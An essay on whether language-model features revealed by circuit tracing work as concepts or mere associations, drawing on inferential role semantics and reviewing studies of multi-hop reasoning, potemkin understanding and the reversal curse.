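# Inferential role in circuit tracing as evidence that language model features are concepts

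## Concepts, associations and inferential roles

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a language model produces the next word of a text. It identifies the internal states, which researchers call features, that are active while the model processes a particular prompt, and estimates how much each contributes to later ones. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains trained neural networks by studying how their parts work. Many features seem to have a recognisable subject, such as a city or a medical symptom.

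Some of these features become active between a question and its answer, where a person would have an intermediate thought. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a feature for Texas may be active, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. Some researchers and philosophers take such findings as evidence that the feature works as a concept. A more sceptical reading is that the feature only links words that tend to occur together. Choosing between these readings requires some view of what a concept is. Inferential role semantics, which is older than language models, fits circuit tracing most naturally. It holds that a mental state has its content because of the part it plays in reasoning.

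### Tokens, forward passes, features and interventions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. One run of the network from the text so far to this prediction is called a forward pass. The model adds one token at a time and then runs again on the extended text, so longer answers take many forward passes. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, which lets readers see the intermediate step. If it answers "Austin" straight away, any intermediate step must happen in the network's internal activity.

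In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe that activity by following one token through the network. The model first turns the token into a list of numbers, called a vector, which is the same whatever the surrounding text. A series of blocks then adds to the vector. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which combines the information now in the vector and adds information stored during training. The vector for "bank" can thus come to reflect that the text is about a river. After the last block, the model converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, and the scores into probabilities.

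A feature is a unit of a model's internal activity that a trained tool extracts. It is active on few inputs and often has a theme one can describe. Researchers need the tool because single neurons rarely have a clear theme. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so one neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of features. An auxiliary network can learn to re-express this activity as a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Circuit tracing uses a related technique, the transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute whether such tools recover the features a model actually uses.

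Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for something that the input is about, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents the content. In what follows, "feature" always means the vehicle. "The Texas feature" is shorthand for a unit that analysts have labelled "Texas", typically after reading the texts on which it is most active. Whether its content really is Texas is in dispute. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, observe that a vehicle could represent an object, a property, a relation or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A feature that is active on the Dallas question could in principle stand for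 Texas, for being in Texas, or for the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. If it stood for the proposition, it should be inactive when the question is about Houston.

An intervention sets a feature's activation to a chosen value during a forward pass to see what changes. In a well-known case that Beckmann and Queloz recount, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but a mere association might well produce the same reply if amplified enough, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of content the feature has.

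### How an association differs from an inference

For a person who knows a little about the United States, the word "Dallas" brings Texas to mind, and it may bring cowboys and Austin to mind as well. These are associations, in which one item makes another more likely to come to mind, but the link doesn't specify how the two are related. Dallas is in Texas, Austin is in the same state as Dallas, and people picture cowboys there, but the associations don't include these differences. Someone who works out the capital of the state containing Dallas uses the relation between a city and its state to get from Dallas to Texas, then the relation between a state and its capital to get from Texas to Austin, and the association with cowboys plays no part in this, however vivid it is.

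Associative content links items so that the presence of one raises the activation of the other, whatever the relation between them. Conceptual content can enter many different inferences, and its contribution to each depends on what accompanies it.

A small model makes the difference exact. Suppose that a system chooses its answer by adding up two association strengths: how strongly a candidate answer goes with the thing in the question, and how strongly it goes with the relation in the question. Write a(y, x) for the strength between answer y and thing x, and b(y, r) for the strength between answer y and relation r. The system gives the answer with the highest sum:

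s(y) = a(y, x) + b(y, r)

Such a system answers the Dallas question correctly by finding the item where two associations overlap. Austin is associated with Dallas, because both are in Texas, and with "capital", because it is one. Houston has only the first association, and Sacramento has only the second. If the question is changed to ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, the system's answer changes from Austin to Houston. It never uses the relation between a particular state and its capital.

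The same system fails on the seasons. Summer comes after spring and winter comes before it; winter comes after autumn and summer comes before it. Let D(x) be the amount by which x goes more strongly with summer than with winter, and let E(r) be the same quantity for the relations "after" and "before". Between these two candidates the system answers "summer" when D(x) + E(r) is positive and "winter" when it is negative. To answer all four questions correctly it would need

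D(spring) + E(after) > 0 and D(autumn) + E(before) > 0,

D(spring) + E(before) < 0 and D(autumn) + E(after) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the upper line gives a positive total, while adding the two in the lower line gives a negative one. But both totals are the sum of the same four numbers, so no choice of strengths can satisfy all four inequalities. A system that answers all four questions correctly must either store each combination separately or let the contribution of "spring" depend on the relation it is paired with.

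Language models can do more than add signals together. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the layers contain non-linear steps that pass a signal on only when the combined input exceeds a threshold, so one feature may have an effect only when another is present. The additive system is still a useful baseline because it can answer the best-known example question in the debate. The difference between a concept and an overlap of associations must therefore lie in how the model reaches "Austin", or in how it behaves on questions with a different structure.

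### Content as a role in reasoning

Inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, is the theory that a state's role in reasoning fixes its content. That role consists of what leads to the state, what follows from it together with other states, and what it rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a simplified example in which having the concept of a vixen means being ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". According to the theory, two states with the same role have the same content, even if one is a pattern of firing in a brain and the other a pattern of numbers in a machine.

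The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed an early form of the idea in the 1950s. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* he compared the use of language to a game and distinguished the moves within it from the ways into and out of it. A speaker enters the game when a red object prompts the thought "this is red", and leaves it when the thought "I shall now raise my hand" ends in a raised hand. Within the game, a speaker can move from one thought to another, as from "this is red" to "this is coloured". A detector has only entries and a switch has only exits, so neither can make such moves.

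In *Conceptual Role Semantics* (1982), Gilbert Harman held that the basic use of symbols is in thinking rather than in communication, and that the contents of thoughts come from the functional roles of the concepts in them. In a passage included in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he describes a concept's role as the part it plays in perception and in reasoning, including practical reasoning that leads to action, and its relations to things in the world, past and future. Because it includes the world, Harman's version of the theory is harder to apply to language models, which have no perception or bodily action in the ordinary sense, than a version that leaves the world out.

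Ned Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) splits meaning into two components, one concerning what a representation refers to and the other its causal role inside the head. The inner component, conceptual role, is the way an expression combines and interacts with others to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. Inference is central to it. A word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of the sentences in which it occurs.

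Block illustrates this with a system that stores sentences internally, among them FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if ... then" provided that the stored sentence interacts with others in the right way. It tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL when combined with FELIX IS A CAT. When combined with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to produce FELIX IS NOT A CAT and to prevent FELIX IS A CAT. When combined with the question whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT. The same sentence thus has different effects depending on what it is combined with, which was not possible in the additive system of associations in the seasons example.

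Two points in Block's account make conceptual role semantics a natural fit for circuit tracing. Block (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Semantics, conceptual role*, presents the theory as an extension of the idea that meaning is use, and counts a symbol's role inside a computer or a brain as part of its use. According to the draft of that entry (Block, 1997), the relevant effects include both a thought's actual effects and those it would have had if other states had been different. Intervening on a feature is a direct way to learn about these counterfactual effects.

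Some versions of the theory lack this advantage. Hartry Field defined sameness of role by conditional probability, so that sentences A and B have the same role if and only if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C. Block objects that such roles are not quite causal. The objection has some force for language models, because one could estimate a model's conditional probabilities from its outputs alone, and a system of stored associations could have the right probabilities. If Field's definition captured everything in a role, circuit tracing would add nothing to the evidence.

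Even the causal version needs a criterion for which effects count as inferential. Block compares conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring eat and flee from predators, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining. Conceptual role is likewise a selection from everything a state causes, limited to what mediates inference, decision and the like. Suppose a Texas feature raises both "Austin" and "cowboys". Its effect on "Austin" belongs to an inferential role and its effect on "cowboys" presumably does not, but the numbers in the network do not distinguish the two. An analyst who draws the chain from Dallas to Austin and leaves out the cowboys has already decided which effects count as inference. To avoid circularity, that decision has to rest on something checkable, such as whether the effect varies with the question as a valid inference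 would.

It is also unclear which inferences belong to a concept. In Block's example, one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not. It seems odd to say that they have different concepts of a tiger, but less odd if they disagree about whether tigers are animals. Block argues that counting only the inferences that hold by definition would leave too few to distinguish the meaning of "cat" from that of "dog", since both lead to "animal". He suggests judging meanings by how similar they are rather than as simply the same or different. This matters for the main example, the inference from Dallas to Texas, which rests on geography rather than definition and would be excluded by a theory that admitted only definitional inferences. If meaning comes in degrees, the example counts, and the appropriate conclusion is that a feature's role resembles that of a concept to some extent.

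Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), rejects the causal reading. He holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment, and that the claim's content depends on what else the speaker ought to accept, what would entitle the speaker to it, and which claims are incompatible with it. A parrot that says "red" in front of red things does not have the concept, because it takes on no commitments by saying the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main division among inferential role theorists, with naturalists such as Block and Harman on one side and normativists such as Brandom on the other. A causal diagram records only what a state does lead to, so tracing cannot establish what it ought to lead to.

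Beckmann and Queloz have two replies on behalf of language models. On some accounts, they note, it is enough that other people can judge whether a thinker applies a concept correctly, and people judge the output of language models all the time. On other accounts, a state must have acquired the function of representing something. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training gives internal states such functions because it selects them for their effects, much as natural selection does. Both replies explain how use can be correct or incorrect, but neither shows that the model undertakes commitments in Brandom's sense, so the argument from circuit tracing is stronger if it relies on the naturalist version of the theory.

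### The generality constraint

Inferential role semantics describes a concept's role in reasoning. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans added a condition on how thoughts are related, called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a person who can think that Austin is a capital and that Houston is humid can also think that Austin is humid, even if they never have. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense. His reason for the constraint was that the thoughts "Austin is a capital" and "Austin is humid" use the same ability to think about Austin, and that someone who has this ability can use it in any suitable thought.

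A philosopher can accept Evans's generality constraint while rejecting inferential role semantics, because the constraint is not a theory of what fixes the content of a thought. It is useful here because it rules out one kind of imitation. A system could store "Dallas, state, capital: Austin" as one indivisible item, and do the same for every other city in the country. It would answer correctly, but it would have no part that corresponds to Texas and could recur in a thought about the Texan climate. In a language model, the analogue of Evans's single ability would be one feature that is active in questions about the capital, climate and governor of Texas and contributes to a different conclusion in each.

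### From a traced role to a concept

With these pieces in place, the argument under examination runs as follows.

1. When a model answers certain questions, a feature F becomes active in response to features for the premises and contributes to features for the conclusion.
2. F is part of how the model gets its answer: changing F changes the answer, and in the way that the corresponding inference would.
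3. Over a range of questions, the causes and effects of F match the inferential role of some concept C, for example the concept of Texas.
4. A state that has the inferential role of C has C as its content.
5. Therefore F has C as its content, and works as a concept rather than as an association between words.

The argument is valid if "match" means that the two roles are exactly the same. No experiment will establish this, since a concept such as Texas enters into more inferences than anyone could test. In practice, the evidence covers part of a role, so it supports only the narrower conclusion that F works like the concept in the respects and on the range of prompts tested.

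Critics can also object that the claims about what F does depend on diagrams of a model's workings, and more than one diagram may fit the same data. Even critics who accept the diagram may deny that a state's role determines its meaning, because a state about something else could have the same role. Researchers look inside the model because different mechanisms can produce correct answers, as the additive system shows in the Dallas case.

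Beckmann and Queloz defend a similar but more cautious position. They start from understanding rather than content. They adopt the view from epistemology that understanding something means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding means forming features and connecting them with others that help to define them. State-of-the-world understanding adds facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Principled understanding means replacing memorised cases with a general procedure. They describe features as functionally analogous to human concepts, which is a weaker claim than that features are concepts.

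Beckmann and Queloz's case for the conceptual level begins with individual features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to many descriptions of the bridge and activates most strongly only when the bridge is present in the input, so "famous landmark" would be the wrong label. They concede that this alone would not persuade a sceptic. Any system that learns to predict complex data efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and a variable can correlate with the bridge without being about it. They respond by drawing on inferential role semantics and on recent criteria by Yetman and Williams, which require that a feature play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards the thing in question and that the model use the feature in a way that explains the model's success.

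The other part concerns connections between features. When a feature for "cat" is active, an MLP layer can add features for "mammal", "furriness" and "pointy-earedness". Beckmann and Queloz compare this with the old idea that grasping the concept "bachelor" requires grasping its connections with "man" and "unmarried", and they cite Sellars, Harman, Brandom and Block for this tradition. In their view, a model that can recall such connections has something like conceptual understanding.

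Beckmann and Queloz's account needs strengthening here. They explain recall with an idealised case in which a single large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature with an "in San Francisco" feature, so that the activity of one raises the other. Such a weight fits the definition of an association, because it raises one item when the other is present, and the relation between them appears only in the label that somebody has given to the output. Connections between features are therefore not enough to establish conceptual content, but evidence that the connections operate selectively would help. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year 1900 might suppress the usual link between the bridge and San Francisco, since the bridge did not yet exist. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this.

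Beckmann and Queloz's classification also places the Dallas example somewhat differently than is usual in the debate. That Dallas is in Texas is a contingent fact, so the step from Dallas to Texas belongs to state-of-the-world understanding, not to the conceptual level. They leave open whether the two can be sharply separated, and Block's problem about tigers is a reason to doubt it. They also insist that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with shallow shortcuts in the same model. If so, one has to ask which mechanism is at work in a given task, since it makes little sense to ask whether language models as such have concepts.

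### Five tests for an inferential role

The literature has no agreed procedure for deciding whether a feature has the inferential role of a concept. The five tests below are this report's own compilation, each based on a condition from one of the works above.

1. Mediation: the feature carries the step from premise to conclusion. The condition comes from Block's definition of conceptual role as the causal relations that mediate inference, and the criteria of Yetman and Williams point the same way. A Texas feature could be active on the Dallas question just as a cowboy feature might be, as a bystander. If suppressing it leaves "Austin" as likely as before, it fails.

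2. Substitution: a counterpart in the feature's place yields the conclusion that the counterpart licenses. If one replaces the activity of the Texas feature with that of a California feature, the answer should become Sacramento. The source is Block's remark that a role includes the effects a state would have had in other circumstances. Beckmann and Queloz report a clear instance from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The experimenters changed the model's internal record of a disc from black to white, and the model went on to produce moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much more informative than the Golden Gate experiment, in which the model merely became preoccupied with the bridge. It does not exclude association, though. The additive system would also switch to Sacramento if one exchanged its Texan associations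 for Californian ones.

3. Recombination: the same feature with a different partner yields a different conclusion. This is the generality constraint of Evans, applied to features, together with Block's principle that a word's meaning is its contribution to many sentences. The test has a weak and a strict form. In the weak form, Texas together with "capital" gives Austin, and Texas together with "largest city" gives Houston; an overlap of associations can pass. In the strict form the questions have the structure of the seasons example, where the effect of one element reverses when its partner changes. There, simple addition fails. A system that had stored each combination separately could still pass, so the test is most telling when the combinations are unlikely to have occurred in the training data.

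4. Independence from wording and language: the feature is active, and has the same effects, whether the text says "Dallas", describes the city without naming it, or is in French. Beckmann and Queloz make this the basic function of a concept and borrow a term for it from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, "same-tracking", which means recognising one thing again under different presentations. A feature that passes is not a link between particular words. It might still be an association between the things that the words stand for, so the test rules out the crudest form of the sceptical reading and leaves a subtler one in play.

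5. Activity when the thing is neither mentioned nor about to be said. The source is Sellars's distinction between moves within language and the ways into and out of it. A feature that is active only when "Texas" stands in the text may be no more than a detector for the word, and a feature that is active only just before the model writes "Texas" may be no more than a preparation for writing it. The Dallas question appears to meet the condition, because Texas is absent from both question and answer. Some caution is in order all the same. "Texas" is a fairly natural continuation of a sentence about Dallas, and the feature may be active partly because the model gives that word some probability. An experimenter should therefore check that the feature raises "Austin" as well as "Texas".

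None of the five tests covers exclusion, which is also part of an inferential role. If the state containing Dallas is Texas, it is not California, and a thinker who accepted both would have made a mistake. Block's Felix example includes exclusion, because one sentence prevents another, and Brandom holds that a claim gets its content partly from what it is incompatible with. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a network could implement exclusion by having an MLP layer lower the activity of a feature for Los Angeles when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

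Evidence of exclusion is easy to misread. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so anything that makes "Austin" more likely lowers the total probability of the alternatives, including "Sacramento", even if the model makes no inference from Texas to not-California. To show exclusion, the Texas feature itself has to inhibit the California feature. This inhibition should also depend on the context. A model needs both features to process a text that compares the tax laws of Texas and California, so a Texas feature that always inhibited the California feature would have the wrong role for a concept of a state.

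## What a model's answers alone can show

A model's answers can show part of a concept's inferential role. Researchers can give the model premises, ask what follows, and change the premises to see whether the conclusion changes as it should. These tests don't require access to the model's internal activity, so they can be run on any model that answers questions. They provide evidence about whether the model recombines what it has learned and whether it can handle new wording. They provide much less evidence about mediation, because a correct answer doesn't reveal which internal states produced it.

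### Asking for each step and then for both

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs an unstated intermediate fact. To test a model on the Dallas question, researchers ask it which state Dallas is in, then what the capital of Texas is, and then the combined question. They require an immediate answer, with no written reasoning, and they look only at the cases in which the model got both single questions right. If there are N such cases, and the model also answers the combined question correctly in M of them, then

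compositionality gap = 1 − M/N

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022. A large gap means a model often has both premises and still fails to reach the conclusion.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Most of the drop was among the smaller models, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion model and the largest. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%.

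An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), looked for the intermediate step itself. It used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate step is identifying Stevie Wonder. The study tested whether describing him indirectly, rather than describing someone else, strengthened the model's internal recall of him, and whether stronger recall made the model use what it had learned about him more consistently. For some types of relation, both effects appeared in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first effect, and only that effect increased in larger models. Because the study measured internal recall as well as answers, it went somewhat beyond behaviour.

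A small gap can mislead too, because a model can answer some combined questions without the intermediate step. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's items, the question is where the maker of the Toyota Alphard, a car, has its headquarters. The answer is the city of Toyota, so a model can get it right by repeating a word from the question. In other cases the subject and the answer appear together in many texts, as Dallas and Austin do. Sohee Yang and colleagues therefore followed their 2024 study with a test designed to exclude such shortcuts. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on this test varied dramatically with the type of bridge entity, even when the models had the separate facts.

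The surest way to exclude a memorised answer is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of made-up facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to answer questions of this kind. The researchers withheld the combined question for another 243 pairs. The models could recall the separate facts in these 243 pairs and combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately.

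The outcome changed when only one of the two facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented links to real things, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language or when it was released. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined them. No text could have contained these answers, so the model must have gone from the person to the language and then to its creator or release year.

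That is good evidence of an intermediate step, but it is also consistent with the sceptical reading of that step. Activity could spread from the person to the language Scala, and from Scala to everything associated with it, while the word "creator" favours people and "release year" favours numbers. This chain of associations would give the right answer without using the relation between a language and its creator. Ruling this out would require questions whose possible answers are all of the same kind.

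Recent models answer multi-step questions much more reliably when the prompt contains the facts than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with reasoning switched off, using facts from the public database Wikidata. The researchers discarded a chain of facts if the database directly linked two items that weren't neighbours in the chain, or if a later item's name appeared in an earlier one, which would exclude the Toyota question. They also dropped any chain containing a fact that the model couldn't give when asked for it alone. When they had to recall the facts, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions, and at most 12% once a chain had four steps. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with sixteen decoy chains, the models correctly answered every two-step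 question.

The scores from memory may still reflect some shortcuts, because two items without a link in Wikidata can appear together in thousands of documents. The perfect score with facts in the prompt can't be explained by memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the models used the relations. If the decoys concerned other people and places, a model could start from the item in the question and follow the links to the end of its chain, whatever they meant. Detkov and colleagues' other benchmark was stricter. It listed the connections in a random network and asked for any point exactly two steps from a given one, so the models had to rule out direct neighbours. The same models got this right only 9% to 40% of the time, although they could almost always name a direct neighbour.

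Smaller models fail on simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt of seven short sentences. The first six give the birth years of three people and match each of three other people to one of them as born in the same year. The last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. No eight-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure on questions about people from a held-out group. Models that correctly named a person's friend and gave that friend's birthday still usually failed when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

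Errors can be informative. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters answered almost all the single-step questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined ones. They typically gave the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This could reflect a two-step procedure that stopped after one step, or an association between Hamlet and Denmark that outweighed the effect of the word "capital".

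One objection to all these tests is that a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model can reliably recall a fact. Yu and colleagues therefore counted a failure to combine facts only when the model had answered consistently across several paraphrases of each question. Their questions concerned dates and events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters had nearly equal scores for stable recall, between 87.7% and 89.9%. On questions that required two facts, one model failed in none of 17 cases, another in three of 25 and the third in nine of 19. The samples are small, and comparing two dates isn't the same as reasoning through a bridge entity. Still, the differences suggest that stable recall of the premises doesn't guarantee the ability to use them together.

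None of these failures shows that a model lacks the relevant concept. When Yu and colleagues let the models reason in writing, they solved 70% to 75% of the cases they had failed. A forward pass runs through the layers once, from first to last, so a model that stores birthplaces in an earlier layer than marriages would find Russ's spouse too late to look up where she was born. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the marriages into early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. The models still failed, so layer order can't be the whole cause. They conjecture that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in one form but needs a different form to start a new search. If they are right, the model has two separate states for "Hay", whereas the inferential role of a concept requires the same state to serve both uses.

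### Defining a concept and applying it

A definition is only one of the inferences in which a concept takes part. Someone who has the concept of a haiku can also recognise one, write one and repair a faulty one. In people these abilities tend to go together, and exams rely on this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the assumption formally. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts strings of text into valid and invalid uses, with f* as the correct one. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if the following holds for every f in F:

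if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A few questions can be enough to test whether a person understands a concept because F is small. People misunderstand haiku, for example, in a limited number of ways. If language models can have interpretations outside F, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

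Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models that correctly define a concept fail to apply it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a definition was correct, the researchers asked the model to judge whether given examples fell under the concept, to produce examples under constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 each for producing and editing. The rate for judging is twice the actual error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The models judged wrongly about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

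Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. The contrast would be firmer if a group of people had answered the same questions, especially for the biases, where experts had to decide which posts from an online forum counted as instances. Their check for inconsistency avoids this difficulty. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it was. On a scale where 1 is chance level and lower scores mean fewer contradictions, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini 0.03. Language models therefore differ in how often they contradict their own examples.

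In the best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to fill in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft", then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model's understanding is not merely a façade, since it did explain the scheme and detect the error. They suggest that explaining and producing may rely on separate circuitry, as in Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers. The failed poem could mean that the model has no suitable mechanism for rhyming, or that it has one that stayed inactive, that it misapplied, or that other mechanisms overrode.

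Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model's failure is ambiguous, and a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan supports their point. They recount that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that its performance deteriorated sharply when they forced detours, and concluded that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. The model had failed because it did not locate the taxi correctly on that map in unfamiliar conditions.

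The reply creates a problem for the argument from inferential role. Suppose that one set of features supports GPT-4o's explanation of rhyme and another supports its attempts at verse. Then the model as a whole may have much of the competence that goes with the concept, but neither set has the concept's full role. A feature that is active when the model defines a rhyme scheme and inactive when it writes one can't be the single ability that Evans had in mind. Researchers who use circuit tracing to find a feature's role in one kind of task therefore can't assume that it has the same role in another.

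### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Many relations support inferences in both directions. Anyone who accepts that the capital of Texas is Austin can also say what Austin is the capital of. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on a fact in one order often fail to retrieve it in the other, and called this the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have observed it in models trained on ordinary text as well as in models trained on invented facts.

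Swapping the two names is not always a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that if the model learned that A stands in relation R to B, the question must use the inverse relation, from B to A. For example, "is the parent of" becomes "is the child of". "Dallas is a city" doesn't imply anything about which city someone has in mind, so a model that answered "Dallas" when asked which one would be reversing the sentence where it shouldn't.

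The curse has an explanation in how models learn. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified network and under stated assumptions, that training on forward facts alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the correct answer scores no higher than any other candidate. Learning "A is B" in such a network strengthens only the connection from A to B.

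Some training methods enable a model to recall facts in both directions by having it predict words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such methods on four benchmarks and examined how the models stored the facts. The models could reverse a fact only if training had explicitly made them predict its first item as well as its second. The internal evidence suggested that they stored the two directions separately, with little sign of a single record that served both. A model can therefore answer correctly in both directions because it has learned two associations.

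The curse is mostly a finding about stored facts, however, and a model can perform differently when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt states that the son of Michael is John and the model must then complete the relation starting from John. The test measures how much more probable the model makes the right name than a wrong one. Small models of the GPT-2 type tended to favour the wrong name. A new design that builds a representation of each sentence reduced this error, a trend similar to one already observed in the larger model Mistral. Difficulty with reversed recall is therefore evidence that a model does not store a fact as a single record it can use in both directions. It is weaker evidence that the model does not grasp the relation, because the model may still infer the reverse when the prompt supplies the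 fact.

### Three systems with the same answers

Suppose a four-question test covers the capital and the largest city of the state containing Dallas and of the state containing Oakland. The correct answers are Austin, Houston, Sacramento and Los Angeles. Three quite different systems get all four right.

One system is a table with four entries, such as "Dallas, capital: Austin". Another is the additive system described earlier. Suppose it gives an association of 1 to two cities in the same state, 1 to a city and a description that fits it, and 0 to every other pair. On the capital question about Dallas, Austin then scores 2, Houston and Sacramento score 1 each, and Los Angeles scores 0. The correct city also scores highest on the other three questions. The last system finds the state and then looks up its capital or largest city, and it is the only one with an internal state corresponding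 to Texas.

More questions of the right form can separate them. Suppose a prompt says that Anna owns the red house and Ben owns the blue one. It also says that Anna's doctor is Carla and her lawyer is David, while Ben's doctor is David and his lawyer is Carla. We can then ask who the doctor and the lawyer of each house's owner are. These four questions have the same structure as the earlier seasons example, so no choice of association strengths gives the right answer to all of them.

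| Added questions | Table | Sum of associations | Two-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas, reworded | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Capital of the state containing Fresno | no entry | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Doctor and lawyer of each house's owner | no entries | at most three of four right | all four right |

The comparison assumes that all three systems recognise paraphrases, and that the sum and the two-step procedure can take in the facts they need. The table has only its stored answers. Rewording the question would rule out a table tied to exact words, but it would not distinguish the sum from the two-step procedure. Adding more Texan cities would not distinguish them either, provided the associations are in place. Asking about an unlisted city rules out the four-entry table, but a larger table could include that city, and for any finite set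 of questions some table gives the same answers.

The size of large tables counts against them. With 1,000 cities, 50 states and ten relations, a table of combined answers needs 10,000 entries. The two-step procedure needs only 1,000 entries to place each city in its state and 500 for the facts about the states. This difference favors the two-step hypothesis, but language models have billions of parameters and can store much more than the two-step procedure requires.

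A harder case is a system that has learned "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and goes straight from Dallas to Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether language models split such questions into steps or encode the combined relation. If the direct system covers every city, questions of this form can't distinguish it from the two-step procedure, but changing a fact might. If both are told that Texas has moved its capital to El Paso, the two-step procedure gives the new answer for every Texan city, while the direct system has to revise its answer for each city separately. Failing this test wouldn't rule out the two-step procedure, because a model may use two steps for facts it learned in training but be unable to do the same with a new fact.

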